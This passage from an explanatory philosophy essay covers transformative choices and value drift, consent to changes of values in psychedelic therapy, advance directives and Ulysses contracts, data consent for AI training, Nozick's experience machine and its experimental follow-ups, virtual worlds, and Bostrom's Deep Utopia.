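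A commitment can justify the choice when two options are *on a par*. *Hard Choices* explains that such options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. If the surgeon's two lives were exactly equal, a small rise in her Hollywood income would make the Hollywood life better. If it doesn't, and neither life is better, they may be on a par. Her existing reasons then don't settle the choice, but she can *commit* herself to one of the lives by putting her will behind it, which gives her a new reason to choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chang thinks the will does this by strengthening an existing reason, such as the needs of the wounded. The surgeon becomes someone for whom those needs count for more.

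If willing something can create a reason for it, people might seem able to justify anything they like. The philosopher Jerry Cohen raised this objection against a related view, using the example of a Mafioso who gives himself a reason to shoot his enemy's kneecaps by deciding to do it. Chang answers that willing can create a reason only when a person's other reasons leave the matter open, and the reasons against shooting someone's kneecaps settle it.

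That deals with the Mafioso, but the condition is hard to apply to transformative choices. Two lives may seem impossible to rank because they are on a par, or because the chooser knows too little about one of them. Someone who commits in the second case may be choosing a life that better information would have ruled out. Clara knows everything about the convent, but commitment doesn't help her either. By her own values, staying is clearly better, so her reasons haven't run out.

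### Smaller steps and a way back

Ullmann-Margalit pointed out that "rational" can mean optimal, merely reasonable, or just not mad. She argued that people who opt, in her sense, cannot choose optimally. She left open whether they can choose reasonably, but suggested taking smaller steps as a way to try. For example, an academic who has taught abroad for a term could go back for a year with the family before deciding whether to emigrate, and by then the decision may no longer seem so large.

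Taking incremental steps removes the sudden break with the old life and the fear of being unable to return. It also replaces guesses with experience, so it is especially useful to people who know little about what they are choosing and fear a nasty surprise. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's page on Shahar Hechtlinger, who studies major life decisions, lists incremental steps among the simple strategies she recommends. Her latest study found that people often use simpler strategies for themselves than they recommend to others.

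As Ullmann-Margalit acknowledged, the strategy isn't always available. Nobody can have a child for a trial period, for example. A trial may also differ from the real thing, as working abroad as a visiting lecturer with a return ticket differs from emigrating. More seriously, a way back protects people only from changes they dislike, so it stops protecting them if the first steps remove their wish to go back.

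### When every step is acceptable

Suppose Nadia is a lawyer who represents tenants facing eviction. A commercial firm offers to fund this work if she spends one day a week on its corporate clients. She accepts, later agrees to spend most of her week on those clients, and eventually stops representing tenants. Her values shift after each move, and the table shows how she would rate all four ways of working at each stage.

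| Nadia's stage | Tenants only | One day for companies | Mostly companies | Companies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| After the first move | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| After the second move | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| After the third move | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Each move gains her one point by the values she holds when she makes it. She could go back at any stage, but she always rates going back below staying where she is. Yet at the start she scored her final position at 1, five points below the life she had. Each decision uses only one row of the table, so the difficulty would remain even if one self's points could never be compared with another's.

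The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether each small step towards a transformation could be rational even if making the whole change at once would not be. For Nadia, the answer depends on how far ahead she looks. Suppose that after the first step she will either stop or complete the transformation, with probability *p* of completing it.

Accepting the first offer: 7(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 7 − 6*p*

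Refusing it: 6

By her initial values, she should accept only if *p* is below 1/6. If she is subject to the end of history illusion, she will underestimate *p*.

That Nadia would have rejected the outcome at the start doesn't prove it is bad. A hard-hearted landowner might become generous through a series of small gifts, each slightly larger than he would once have considered, and he too would have been appalled at the start to learn where they would lead. Love often grows similarly, from coffee to dinner to a shared life that neither person could have imagined when they met.

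Callard's account offers a way to tell aspiration from drift. On her view, a change is a person's own work if they make it because they see a reason to become the kind of person it will make them. Nadia had a reason for every move, such as the money for her tenants, but none of them was a reason to become a corporate lawyer. Jane listened to each symphony partly because she wanted to become someone who loves music. If both women had learned at the start where they were heading, Jane would have been encouraged and Nadia would have refused the first offer. Callard allows that parents and teachers can help an aspirant as long as they don't do the work for her, and one could hold an AI system to the same standard.

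Katsafanas's explanation of his running is not enough by itself to distinguish aspiration from drift. Both he and Nadia had good reasons at each stage, and their reasons changed along the way. He differs from her because he set out to enjoy running. An ordinary wish to acquire a value can therefore distinguish aspiration from drift, whether or not proleptic reasons are a special kind of reason.

Ullmann-Margalit contrasts two unfaithful wives in fiction: Effi Briest, who drifts into an affair, and Anna Karenina, who seems to opt for hers. She also suggests that some drifters deceive themselves by ignoring signs that would be clear to an informed observer.

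The distinction shows whether a change is a person's own work, not whether it is an improvement. The landowner became more generous by drifting, while the boy who admires gangsters is working hard at becoming worse. But someone who wants to avoid drifting can compare each step with where they started, as well as with the step before. Nadia could write down at the start what she would consider going too far, and ask a friend to read it to her before each move. She wouldn't have to obey the note, just as the landowner shouldn't obey one from his hard-hearted youth. But she would have to explain what she had learned since writing it, and that she had got used to corporate work would be a weak answer.

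## When is consent to a change of values valid?

An unwise choice can still give someone else permission to act. Suppose the firm that hired Nadia described each new arrangement honestly, and she agreed every time. She may have chosen badly, but the firm didn't wrong her by giving her work she had accepted. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, gives the example of a drunk first-time gambler who bets his life savings on one spin of a roulette wheel. The bet is foolish, but the casino may keep his stake if he loses. Conversely, a surgeon who notices an infected appendix during another operation may be right that removing it would benefit the patient, but the patient hasn't agreed to that.

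Transformative choices are hard to make well because people can't imagine the result and may judge it differently afterwards. These difficulties undermine consent only if valid consent requires as much knowledge as a wise choice does.

### Permission without full knowledge

Valid consent usually doesn't require knowing what an experience will be like. People validly agree to marry, have children and undergo surgery without knowing this. In medicine, patients need to understand the *material* facts, those that bear on their decision. Jacobs points out that nobody needs to know the exact size of the needle to consent to a blood test. But something has gone wrong if a patient who longs for children agrees to a treatment without realising that it often causes infertility.

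The standard for valid consent is higher in medicine than elsewhere. Someone who orders champagne in a club without asking the price still has to pay for it. Doctors must explain more because they know much more than their patients and because patients are giving up important rights over their own bodies. A gambler who wrongly believes that black is due after four reds has still made a valid bet, but a volunteer who believes that a clinical trial is designed for their own benefit, when its purpose is to produce data, may not have validly consented to take part.

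A person can knowingly accept something unknown. Jacobs imagines paying a stallholder $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides, with a surprise for anyone who rolls a one. The player can agree to this because they know how little they know. The agreement would be invalid if the stallholder had secretly removed the one, if the player had been threatened, or if the player was too confused to understand that they were gambling.

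By this standard, people can consent to become vampires without knowing what it is like, provided nobody hides material facts from them, such as having to sleep in a coffin. They must also understand that their values may change, because that is itself a material fact. Someone who expects better eyesight but no change in values has not consented to become a vampire.

### What psychedelic trials have found

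Doctors already face this problem with psychedelic therapy. Researchers are testing psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, with psychotherapy as a treatment for depression and addiction. Participants often describe a session as one of the most meaningful experiences of their lives. In an early pooled analysis that Jacobs cites, 18 percent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 percent said they had changed for the worse. Asked about their relationships with other people, 25 percent reported a change for the better and 7 percent a change for the worse.

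The best-known finding about personality concerns openness, a trait that includes curiosity and sensitivity to art, and *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* recounts its history. Researchers who pooled two placebo-controlled trials found that healthy volunteers were more open 14 months after a high dose of psilocybin, although the original trial had found no significant increase. Another team found an increase after six months in a study without a placebo group, but its later placebo-controlled trial found no significant increase a month after the drug.

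Personality changes in depressed patients are hard to attribute to psilocybin itself. Erritzoe, Roseman and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, found that 20 patients were less neurotic (prone to feeling anxious and low) and more extraverted three months after treatment, but the study had no control group. Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023), in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, compared psilocybin with a common antidepressant. Neuroticism fell by 0.63 with psilocybin, in the units of the study's statistical model. A later review, *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*, gives a fall of 0.38 for the antidepressant. Another review, *Catalyst for change*, reports that the two treatments did not differ significantly in their effects on personality. Some of the change may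 therefore come from recovering from depression, whatever the treatment.

A newer trial measured both personality and values. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) gave 89 healthy volunteers either 10 milligrams of psilocybin, 25 milligrams or a placebo. The groups did not differ in personality after 8 or 85 days, and the earlier finding about openness did not recur. But the volunteers who took psilocybin said their values had changed more. On a scale from −2 (strong decrease) to +2 (strong increase), their average reported change after 85 days was almost 0.5, compared with 0.1 in the placebo group. They said they appreciated life more, accepted themselves more and cared more about others.

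These reports may exaggerate the change. Most volunteers could probably tell whether they had taken psilocybin, and many people expect it to change them. The questionnaire also relied on the volunteers' own estimates of how much they had changed, not on a comparison of their answers before and after the drug. The groups did not differ on tests of empathy and social responsibility that the volunteers completed both before and after the drug.

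Research on beliefs has similar weaknesses. *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (Nayak and Griffiths, 2022) surveyed 1,606 people about their views before and after a psychedelic experience. The share who attributed consciousness to insects rose from 33 to 57 percent. But the survey included only people who said the experience had changed their beliefs, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* links a move away from physicalism to greater well-being, but notes that its participants may have been unusually prone to such shifts.

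Doctors can therefore tell patients that many people say psilocybin changed their values, a few say it changed them for the worse, and nobody knows how large the changes really are. A reasonable patient would want to hear this before agreeing to take it.

### Enhanced consent

In *Ethics and ego dissolution*, Smith and Sisti (2021) propose a longer consent process for psilocybin than for other psychiatric drugs. A doctor prescribing an ordinary antidepressant can cover the common and the severe side effects in a few minutes. Before psilocybin, they would tell patients that they may become more spiritual, whether or not they are spiritual now, and that their families may see them as different. Smith and Sisti would then ask patients, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?"

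An atheist might accept that other people feel they meet God on psilocybin, but assume she would never believe such an experience of her own was real. The consent conversation should get her to consider that she might. It should also cover the risks of severe anxiety, psychosis and reliving a trauma.

Too much warning could make psilocybin treatment less effective. The drug may work partly by making patients suggestible, and patients who know this may resist suggestion. Smith and Sisti reply that doctors can't withhold a material fact for that reason, and that some patients won't want a drug that makes them adopt beliefs they would otherwise reject.

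A more basic objection is that no conversation can convey an experience that people call indescribable. Smith and Sisti answer that people validly consent to marriage, new jobs and moving house even though they can't fully imagine them beforehand. Jacobs finds the comparison weak because a spouse is not a professional with a duty of care towards a vulnerable person who knows less than they do.

Jacobs argues that informed consent both gives the doctor permission and helps patients choose the treatment that fits their values. He thinks enhanced consent can do the first but not the second, because patients can't know what the experience will be like or what they will care about afterwards. He doesn't conclude that the therapy is wrong. He would keep the requirement of permission, tell patients plainly that they are taking a leap of faith, and perhaps replace the term "informed consent" with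 something like "reflective commitment".

His best evidence comes from a trial of psilocybin for smokers who had tried to quit an average of seven times. Those who succeeded often said afterwards that quitting was one of the least important effects of the treatment, which shows that they hadn't foreseen what it would mean to them. But they had wanted to stop smoking, and they did. The treatment went against their earlier values only if it also changed them in ways they would have refused, which Smith and Sisti's question is meant to test.

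Jacobs's claim about values also relies on Paul's premise that people can't judge an experience they can't imagine, and the mystery box example counts against that premise. Someone with severe depression who has tried several other treatments knows how bad their present life is, and can learn how often psilocybin has helped similar patients. That may be enough for them to choose in line with their values. A smoker who is otherwise happy has more to lose from a change of outlook, so they have more reason to try nicotine patches first.

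### Margo's directive

Patients can also change their minds during a session, and Smith and Sisti say the new wish can override the earlier one. Some therapists, for example, hold a distressed patient's hand. If a patient agreed to this beforehand but now refuses, the therapist must not touch them, even if the drug has impaired the patient's judgement. If a patient refused beforehand but now asks for it, the therapist may sometimes agree, ideally after consulting a colleague.

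Dementia causes the same conflict with much more at stake. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mystery novels without keeping her place, painted the same picture repeatedly, and seemed to him one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, before developing dementia, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she caught afterward. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

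Dworkin sided with the earlier Margo. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich or a piece of music, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thought she could no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so the view she formed when she was able to remains authoritative. He accepted that there might be other reasons to treat her but held that doing so would violate her autonomy.

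The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser wrote in 1995 that Margo's doctors should protect her as she is now, a person who enjoys her days. She argued that many people have no plan for the overall shape of their lives. People who sign advance directives may also know little about what living with dementia is like, and they can't revise their decision once they find out.

Dresser's point about ignorance fits the evidence that healthy people expect disability to be worse than disabled people find it. But it doesn't apply to everyone who signs a directive. A woman may correctly predict that she would be content and still hate the idea of being content in that way, like the man who feared becoming a boring father. A doctor who followed her directive would still be letting a happy woman die because of a view she can no longer understand. If she smiles and holds out her hand for the pills, it is hard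 to believe that her old signature is sufficient reason to withhold them.

Lawmakers and judges have reached different compromises. In England and Wales, an advance refusal is invalid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a doctor may, under strict conditions, end the life of a patient with advanced dementia on the basis of an earlier written request.

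### Binding a later self

Some people with bipolar disorder write a *Ulysses contract* while they are well. It asks doctors to admit and treat them when certain signs of mania appear, even if they object at the time. The name refers to the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dutch law has allowed such documents since 2008. In 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues published a survey of people with bipolar disorder in Britain. About four in five of those who commented on the idea supported it, and most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

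The young Russian's document has the same structure, but he can still think clearly when he becomes a cynic in middle age. Mania impairs judgement in ways that doctors can recognise without deciding which values are better. Mania also passes, so the patient can recover, reread the contract and change it, which Margo will never be able to do.

Ulysses contracts are still open to abuse. Hospital staff could treat every objection as a symptom, and then no refusal would count. The contract should therefore list signs that others can check, such as three nights without sleep or a sudden spending spree, so that staff can't treat disagreement alone as evidence of illness. A contract that bound someone merely because they had come to want different things would be much harder to defend.

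### Choosing for an infant

An infant has no earlier wishes to consult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deaf children who receive cochlear implants ideally get them before the age of three, so their parents have to decide. The choice affects how a child perceives the world and which community they grow up in. Deaf communities have their own languages and offer goods that hearing communities can't, and some disability advocates hold that being deaf is a different way of living, no worse than hearing.

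The encyclopedia's entry discusses an argument that parents wrong nobody, whichever option they choose. The same infant could become a hearing adult or a deaf adult, and the two would be so different that for either to wish for the other's life would be like wishing not to exist. And if neither can know what the other life is like, neither can show that they would have been better off with it.

This argument proves too much, because it implies that parents who raised a child in a locked room would wrong nobody, provided the experience shaped the child deeply enough. The child is the same individual however they develop, and people can judge lives they can't imagine. The argument does show that the grown child's approval can't settle whether the parents wronged them, because people raised in either community may be glad they were raised there.

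Since a deaf infant can't consent to a cochlear implant, parents need a different justification. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off important options before the child can choose. This seems to favour the implant, because an adult can stop using it but can't learn spoken language as a toddler. The right also favours teaching the child sign language, so that they can join the Deaf community later. Waiting until the child can consent isn't neutral, because by then their early years will have largely settled the choice.

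### A right to choose without interference

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) considers Siavash, who is thinking of leaving a well-paid job in the city to become a teacher. His best friend, Shireen, wonders whether to stop him. Akhlaghi argues that she can't justify interfering on the grounds that teaching would be bad for him, because she can't know this beforehand. Even if she could predict his future preferences, she would have no obvious reason to prioritize either those or his present ones.

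He proposes that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to make a transformative choice and so discover how their life will go and who they will become. He bases this *right to revelatory autonomy* on the value of having some part in making oneself. Others have a matching duty not to interfere, which grows stronger the more a choice is likely to affect someone's core values. Shireen would therefore need a much better reason to stop Siavash from changing career than to stop him from trying his first cheeseburger.

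Other moral reasons can outweigh the right. Others may stop someone from going on a killing spree, and friends may stop someone from cutting off their own legs, even if the person wants to find out what it is like.

Akhlaghi thinks even rational persuasion can be a violation. Shireen might argue so early or so forcefully that Siavash never thinks the matter through for himself, or she might speak as if she knew what teaching would be like for him. Akhlaghi does allow some advice. In its summary of his work, Christ's College, Cambridge, gives the example of factual information that the person has asked for.

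Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree that people interfere in such choices more often than they should, but they deny that this shows there is a new right. They argue that the proposed right leaves out many transformative choices and includes many that are unlikely to transform anyone. They also think Akhlaghi's account faces the same problem of ignorance as the views he rejects. That last criticism seems fair, because if the strength of the duty depends on how much a choice is likely to change someone, Shireen still has to predict how teaching would affect Siavash.

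Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a corresponding right to refuse transformative experiences, also based on people's authorship of their own lives. This right is easier to accept because most people already think nobody may change another adult's values without permission. Having either right does not make a particular act of consent valid. Siavash may be entitled to decide without pressure from Shireen, but if a school lied to him about the job, it would still have obtained his agreement unfairly.

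### Approval afterwards and the right to withdraw

Suppose a vampire bites someone who is asleep, and the victim wakes up delighted. The victim can forgive the vampire and agree to stay a vampire. But permission has to exist when someone acts on it, and the sleeper had given none. If later approval were enough, it would be permissible to do anything to people as long as it changed them enough to make them grateful. Jacobs notes that if no vampires regret the change, this is less reassuring than it sounds, for much the same reason that "I'll be glad I did it" is often a poor argument.

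Doctors may treat unconscious patients in emergencies because a reasonable patient would probably agree and nobody can ask them. Most of those patients are grateful afterwards, but their gratitude can't be the justification, since the treatment is justified even if the patient dies. The emergency justification doesn't apply to a sleeping person whom the vampire could have woken and asked.

Later approval is still useful evidence. Patients with bipolar disorder who recover and endorse the treatment they resisted are judging it by much the same values they held when they signed the contract. When a change of values tends to make people approve of the change, later disapproval is stronger evidence than approval, because they disapprove despite that tendency.

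The right to withdraw has a similar weakness. Patients in ordinary psychotherapy can notice how they are changing and stop after the fifth session, but Smith and Sisti point out that a single dose of psilocybin can work too quickly for that. Slow treatment has its own difficulty. Jacobs quotes Saks and Golshan, who compare psychoanalysis with religious conversion. People may imagine they can simply return to how they were, but once they have converted, "It is too late to go back" and they no longer want to.

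Consent can be valid even when its result is irreversible, as with an appendectomy. A change of values raises a further problem because it can remove the wish to object, which a patient keeps after surgery. For someone who converts and joins a religious community, the right to leave still matters if they have doubts, and it discourages leaders from making the community unpleasant. But the fact that nobody has left doesn't show that everyone still consents in the way they did at the start.

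People therefore need protection earlier, while they can still judge by their original values. A convent can require several years of temporary vows before permanent ones, and a novice can spend some of that time with family who knew her before she entered. Like Nadia, she can also write down at the start which changes would alarm her.

### The autonomy trap

People normally give consent to control their own lives. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that consent can have the opposite effect, which they call the *autonomy trap*, when people let companies use their personal data, for example to train an AI model. The resulting systems may later restrict those people's options, influence their choices or imitate them.

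They describe three ways this can happen. A system can build a profile of someone and use it to decide what they see and how others see them, which may reinforce some parts of their identity and suppress others. Lenders can use financial data that a person once agreed to share to classify them as a bad risk, which makes it harder for them to borrow money or find housing. A company that holds recordings of someone's voice can use them to generate statements the person never made and would find objectionable.

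Withdrawing consent may not help someone whose data a company has already used to train a model, because removing the data's influence is difficult and may require training the model again. This differs from the convert's problem because the person may still object but have no practical way to undo what they agreed to.

The argument needs a limit, since many valid agreements reduce later freedom. People take out mortgages and make wedding vows, and a Ulysses contract exists only to restrict a later self. In these cases people know roughly what they are giving up. Pistilli and Trevelin's examples are more troubling because the person can't foresee the restriction. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks has no reason to expect that their voice will be used to endorse a politician.

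Most of their examples concern lost options and lost control over one's image, and they offer no measurements of changed values. The argument applies to values most directly when a system selects what someone sees. If a person lets the system learn their tastes and it then shows them mainly what fits, they may no longer come across things that would have led them to want something else. They consented to the use of their data, but not to a gradual change in what they want, unless someone told them this might happen. By the time they are asked to renew their consent, their answer may partly reflect what the system has shown them.

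## Should people enter an engineered world or a life of abundance?

A system that picks what people read and watch controls part of their experience, but an immersive world could supply nearly all of it. The philosopher Robert Nozick described the extreme case in a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* known as *The Experience Machine* (Nozick 1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate a woman's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached. She picks her next two years from a large library of experiences, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the two years after that. Inside, she believes everything is really happening. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out and look after them. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

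Nozick was arguing against *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. A hedonist should apparently plug in. Nozick thought most people would refuse, for three reasons. They want to do things, not only experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

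When Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989, he compared it to a happy life that rests on deception, in which a person's spouse is secretly unfaithful and their friends sneer at their paintings in private. Few parents would wish that life for their child. But he also conceded, in a point readers often overlook, that using the machine for a while might be fine, because it could teach people things or change them in ways that improved their actual lives.

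### The transformation machine

Nozick imagined two further machines to meet the objections to the original one. A *transformation machine* turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, "compatible with our staying us". Someone could use it to become brave and kind before getting into the tank. Nozick thought surely nobody would do this, so something must matter besides experience and character. A *result machine* produces any result in the world that its user would have produced, which would satisfy the wish to make a difference. Nozick was most disturbed by all three machines' "living of our lives for us".

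Nozick never argued that people should refuse the transformation machine if they meant to go on living in the real world. The machine has one clear advantage over the vampire's bite, because the earlier self chooses what to become. Pettigrew's Giang, who wanted to care less about seriousness, could have used it instead of spending months with Gail.

Even so, users may not understand what they are asking for. Suppose a timid accountant asks the machine for courage. Once braver, he decides that accountancy was a way of hiding, leaves his wife and goes off to report on wars. He got what he asked for, but his earlier self would have been horrified. If he had become braver slowly, he could have noticed where courage was leading him and stopped. That is a practical reason to prefer Callard's aspiration to a machine, even for people who see no special value in the effort.

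### What the experiments found

Most people refuse Nozick's original offer. Weijers put it to 79 first-year students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 of them (84 percent) preferred reality. Philosophers answered similarly in PhilPeople's *Survey Results* (2020), where 77 percent of 1,642 would not enter the machine and 13 percent would.

Some of these refusals are weak evidence about hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had tried to rule that out. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much, since Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence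 that philosophers aren't immune to such mistakes.

Another possible explanation is *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a program in an experience machine, and that they could now unplug. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 percent of those told nothing about their real life chose to unplug, compared with 13 percent of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50 percent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

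De Brigard concluded that people value the life they already have, whether or not it is real. If they had cared mainly about reality, the offer of reality plus a fortune should have persuaded nearly everyone. But the results also suggest that people don't care only about keeping their present life, since about half chose to leave it for one they knew nothing about. The study was small, with 24 students in each group, so the difference between 54 and 50 percent is a single person. De Brigard also never asked any of them Nozick's original question.

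Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking his students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. About 55 percent said that Boris should choose the machine. In an earlier version of the experiment, 60 percent favored the machine when Boris had already spent half his life in one, and 48 percent when he had not. Status quo bias may therefore account for about 12 points. Other changes, such as choosing for a stranger, seem to explain much of the remaining difference from Nozick's case.

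A student could recommend the machine to Boris and still value reality, if they thought the extra pleasure outweighed it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made Boris's two possible lives equally happy. Of 81 participants, 73 chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland has a fair reply. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers, and when asked to explain their choice, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The experiment is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much, because even a tiny weight would decide between two equally happy lives.

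Much of that weight may come from attachment to other people. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), 42 percent of 140 Americans accepted a machine that offered a far more enjoyable life. Another 101 read the same story but were told that all their friends and relatives had already entered their own machines and would be out of reach whatever the participant decided, and 68 percent of them accepted. De Brigard's students would also have lost everyone they knew by unplugging, so some of those who stayed may have acted out of loyalty rather than bias.

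Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine's tank with pills. Their *experience pill* makes people feel much better without changing how they perceive the world, and their *functioning pill* improves what they can do. In the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024), Hindriks said that about 70 percent of participants rejected the original machine, while 53 percent would take the experience pill and 89 percent the functioning pill. People seem more willing to accept a change that keeps them in touch with the world, and more willing still if it helps them act in it. But pills are also more familiar than tanks and electrodes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

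Status quo bias explains part of the resistance to Nozick's machine, but not the preference for a real life over an equally happy simulated one. *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being*, a 2018 paper in *Utilitas*, treats people's answers as calculations about trade-offs. This fits the pattern well, because someone can refuse the machine when life is good and accept it when the alternative is prison without changing their mind about what matters.

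### A satisfied user and an uncertain one

In Nozick's thought experiment, the machine is guaranteed to give its users the experiences they want, and he asks whether that is enough. People in Paul's cases have no such guarantee. A real immersive world would raise both problems, because it might disappoint people, and even if it didn't, they could still ask whether satisfaction was all they wanted.

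An engineered world might also change what satisfies the people who enter it. Suppose Tomas is too ill to climb mountains, so he enters an immersive world to climb them there. A year later he has given up climbing and spends his days defending his rank in a guild of players. He rates this life 9 out of 10. Before he entered, he would have rated it 3. If the company that runs the world asks whether he is satisfied, he will truthfully answer yes, but he won't be satisfied in the way he hoped to be when he signed up.

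Nozick's own machine has the same gap. Its user comes out every two years to choose again, and her choice may depend on how the last two years have changed her. Someone who began by wanting to write great novels might come out wanting only applause, and choose her next program accordingly. Each program gives her what she wanted when she chose it, yet after ten years she could be living a life she would have despised at the start. Nadia's career changed in the same way, through a series of acceptable steps.

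### Can a virtual life be a real one?

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that life in a virtual world can be fully real and as valuable as life outside one. On his view, virtual objects are digital objects, made of data in a computer. A virtual sword isn't made of steel, but it exists, has effects, and doesn't vanish when people stop believing in it. Two people who talk in a virtual café are having a real conversation and may become real friends. An experienced user isn't under an illusion, since she knows the café is virtual.

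This answers much of what Nozick said against his machine. Its user lives out a program, whereas people in interactive virtual worlds "make real choices rather than simply living out a script", as Chalmers says (quoted in Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded*). Someone who gives up an evening to help a confused newcomer in a virtual city is being kind, so she isn't a blob in a tank. The city is man-made, but so are physical cities, and people lead good lives in them. Chalmers accepts that some people will reasonably miss nature or their physical bodies, but he denies that a life without them must be poor.

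Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman, replying in 2019 to an earlier paper by Chalmers, argued that virtual objects are fictional. The data and images exist, as a toy dragon does, but they are props in a game of make-believe, and there is no dragon. If so, killing a virtual dragon is more like acting in a play than hunting. The dispute matters little for the café, because everyone agrees that the two people and their conversation are real, but it matters more for someone whose proudest achievements are all virtual. Speer (2025), in *The Good Life+*, notes that classical accounts of well-being stress authenticity and deny that virtual worlds can provide authentic experiences.

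Chalmers's argument is weakest when the other people in a virtual world are AI characters. If the friend in the café is one of them, showing that the café is real doesn't show that the friend has a mind. An immersive world full of AI characters might therefore be as lonely as Nozick's tank, even though its user made every choice herself.

Ownership is another difference from the physical world. A company can alter a virtual city, raise the rent on everything in it or switch it off, and a person who has spent ten years there may have nowhere else to go. Emigrants can face hostile governments, but those governments can't delete the land itself.

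If Chalmers is right about all of it, entering a virtual world permanently would resemble emigrating. A life can be entirely real and still be one that the earlier self would have refused. Someone deciding whether to enter should therefore worry less about whether the world is real than about who else is in it, who controls it and how easily they could leave. In *The Experience Machine*, Gualeni suggests a more modest use for virtual worlds, as tools for discovering and remaking oneself rather than places to find satisfaction. This is close to what Nozick allowed in 1989. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) offers some support for going further, since users of the online world Second Life find meaning and fulfilment there.

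Users built the world of Second Life by hand, but AI systems can now generate worlds on request. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turned a written description into a scene that a person could move through in real time, at 24 frames a second. Users could also type in changes, such as different weather. The scenes stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and Google DeepMind said that simulating how several independent characters interact was still an open research problem. In November 2025 World Labs released Marble, which made lasting three-dimensional worlds from text, pictures or video that people could view through a headset. Nobody could have lived in these worlds, but the limits of systems from 2025 are a poor guide to what such systems can do at the end of 2026.

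Like Nozick's machine, a world generated on request could be tailored to a single user, and it could adjust to that user from minute to minute. Second Life lacks this feature because thousands of people share it, and it doesn't change when one of them is bored. In a generated world, Tomas might never come across a mountain he couldn't climb or a person who found him tiresome.

### A world without necessary work

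Material abundance could change people without putting them in a virtual world. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case in which technology has reached its limits and politics has gone well, and asks what people would then do with themselves.

Bostrom calls it *shallow redundancy* when machines do all the paid jobs and people fill their time with sport, cooking, gardening and their children. He thinks technology could go on to remove the point of many leisure activities too, which he calls *deep redundancy*. There is less reason to go running if a pill keeps everyone fit, or to spend a Saturday choosing curtains if a machine can pick the ones the buyer will like best. Robots might even do some of the work of bringing up children better than parents.

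People in this world can also redesign their own minds. They can remove boredom, strengthen their love of music or make themselves content with anything. Bostrom's world combines all three of Nozick's machines, because people can have any experience they like, get any result without effort and become whoever they want to be.

Bostrom thinks a good deal of value would survive. People could still feel pleasure, have experiences rich in beauty and understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they use a club even though carrying the ball to the hole would be easier. They would also still have purposes that come from other people and from shared traditions. For example, if a grandmother wants her grandson to visit, he can't satisfy her by sending a robot.

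The grandmother is the best of these examples because her wish gives her grandson something to do that no machine could do for him. Artificial purposes are less convincing. The philosopher Bernard Suits described a utopia of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), and his hero foresees that its inhabitants might decide their lives weren't worth living if they came to believe they were only playing. In a world like Bostrom's, they could edit that thought out of their minds, but their contentment would then no longer show that their lives were good, since they would be content with bad ones too. Bostrom sees this difficulty and distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life. A change to the brain can stop people feeling bored without making their lives any less boring. People who edited themselves in this way would go well beyond adaptive preferences, which at least form without anyone designing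 them.

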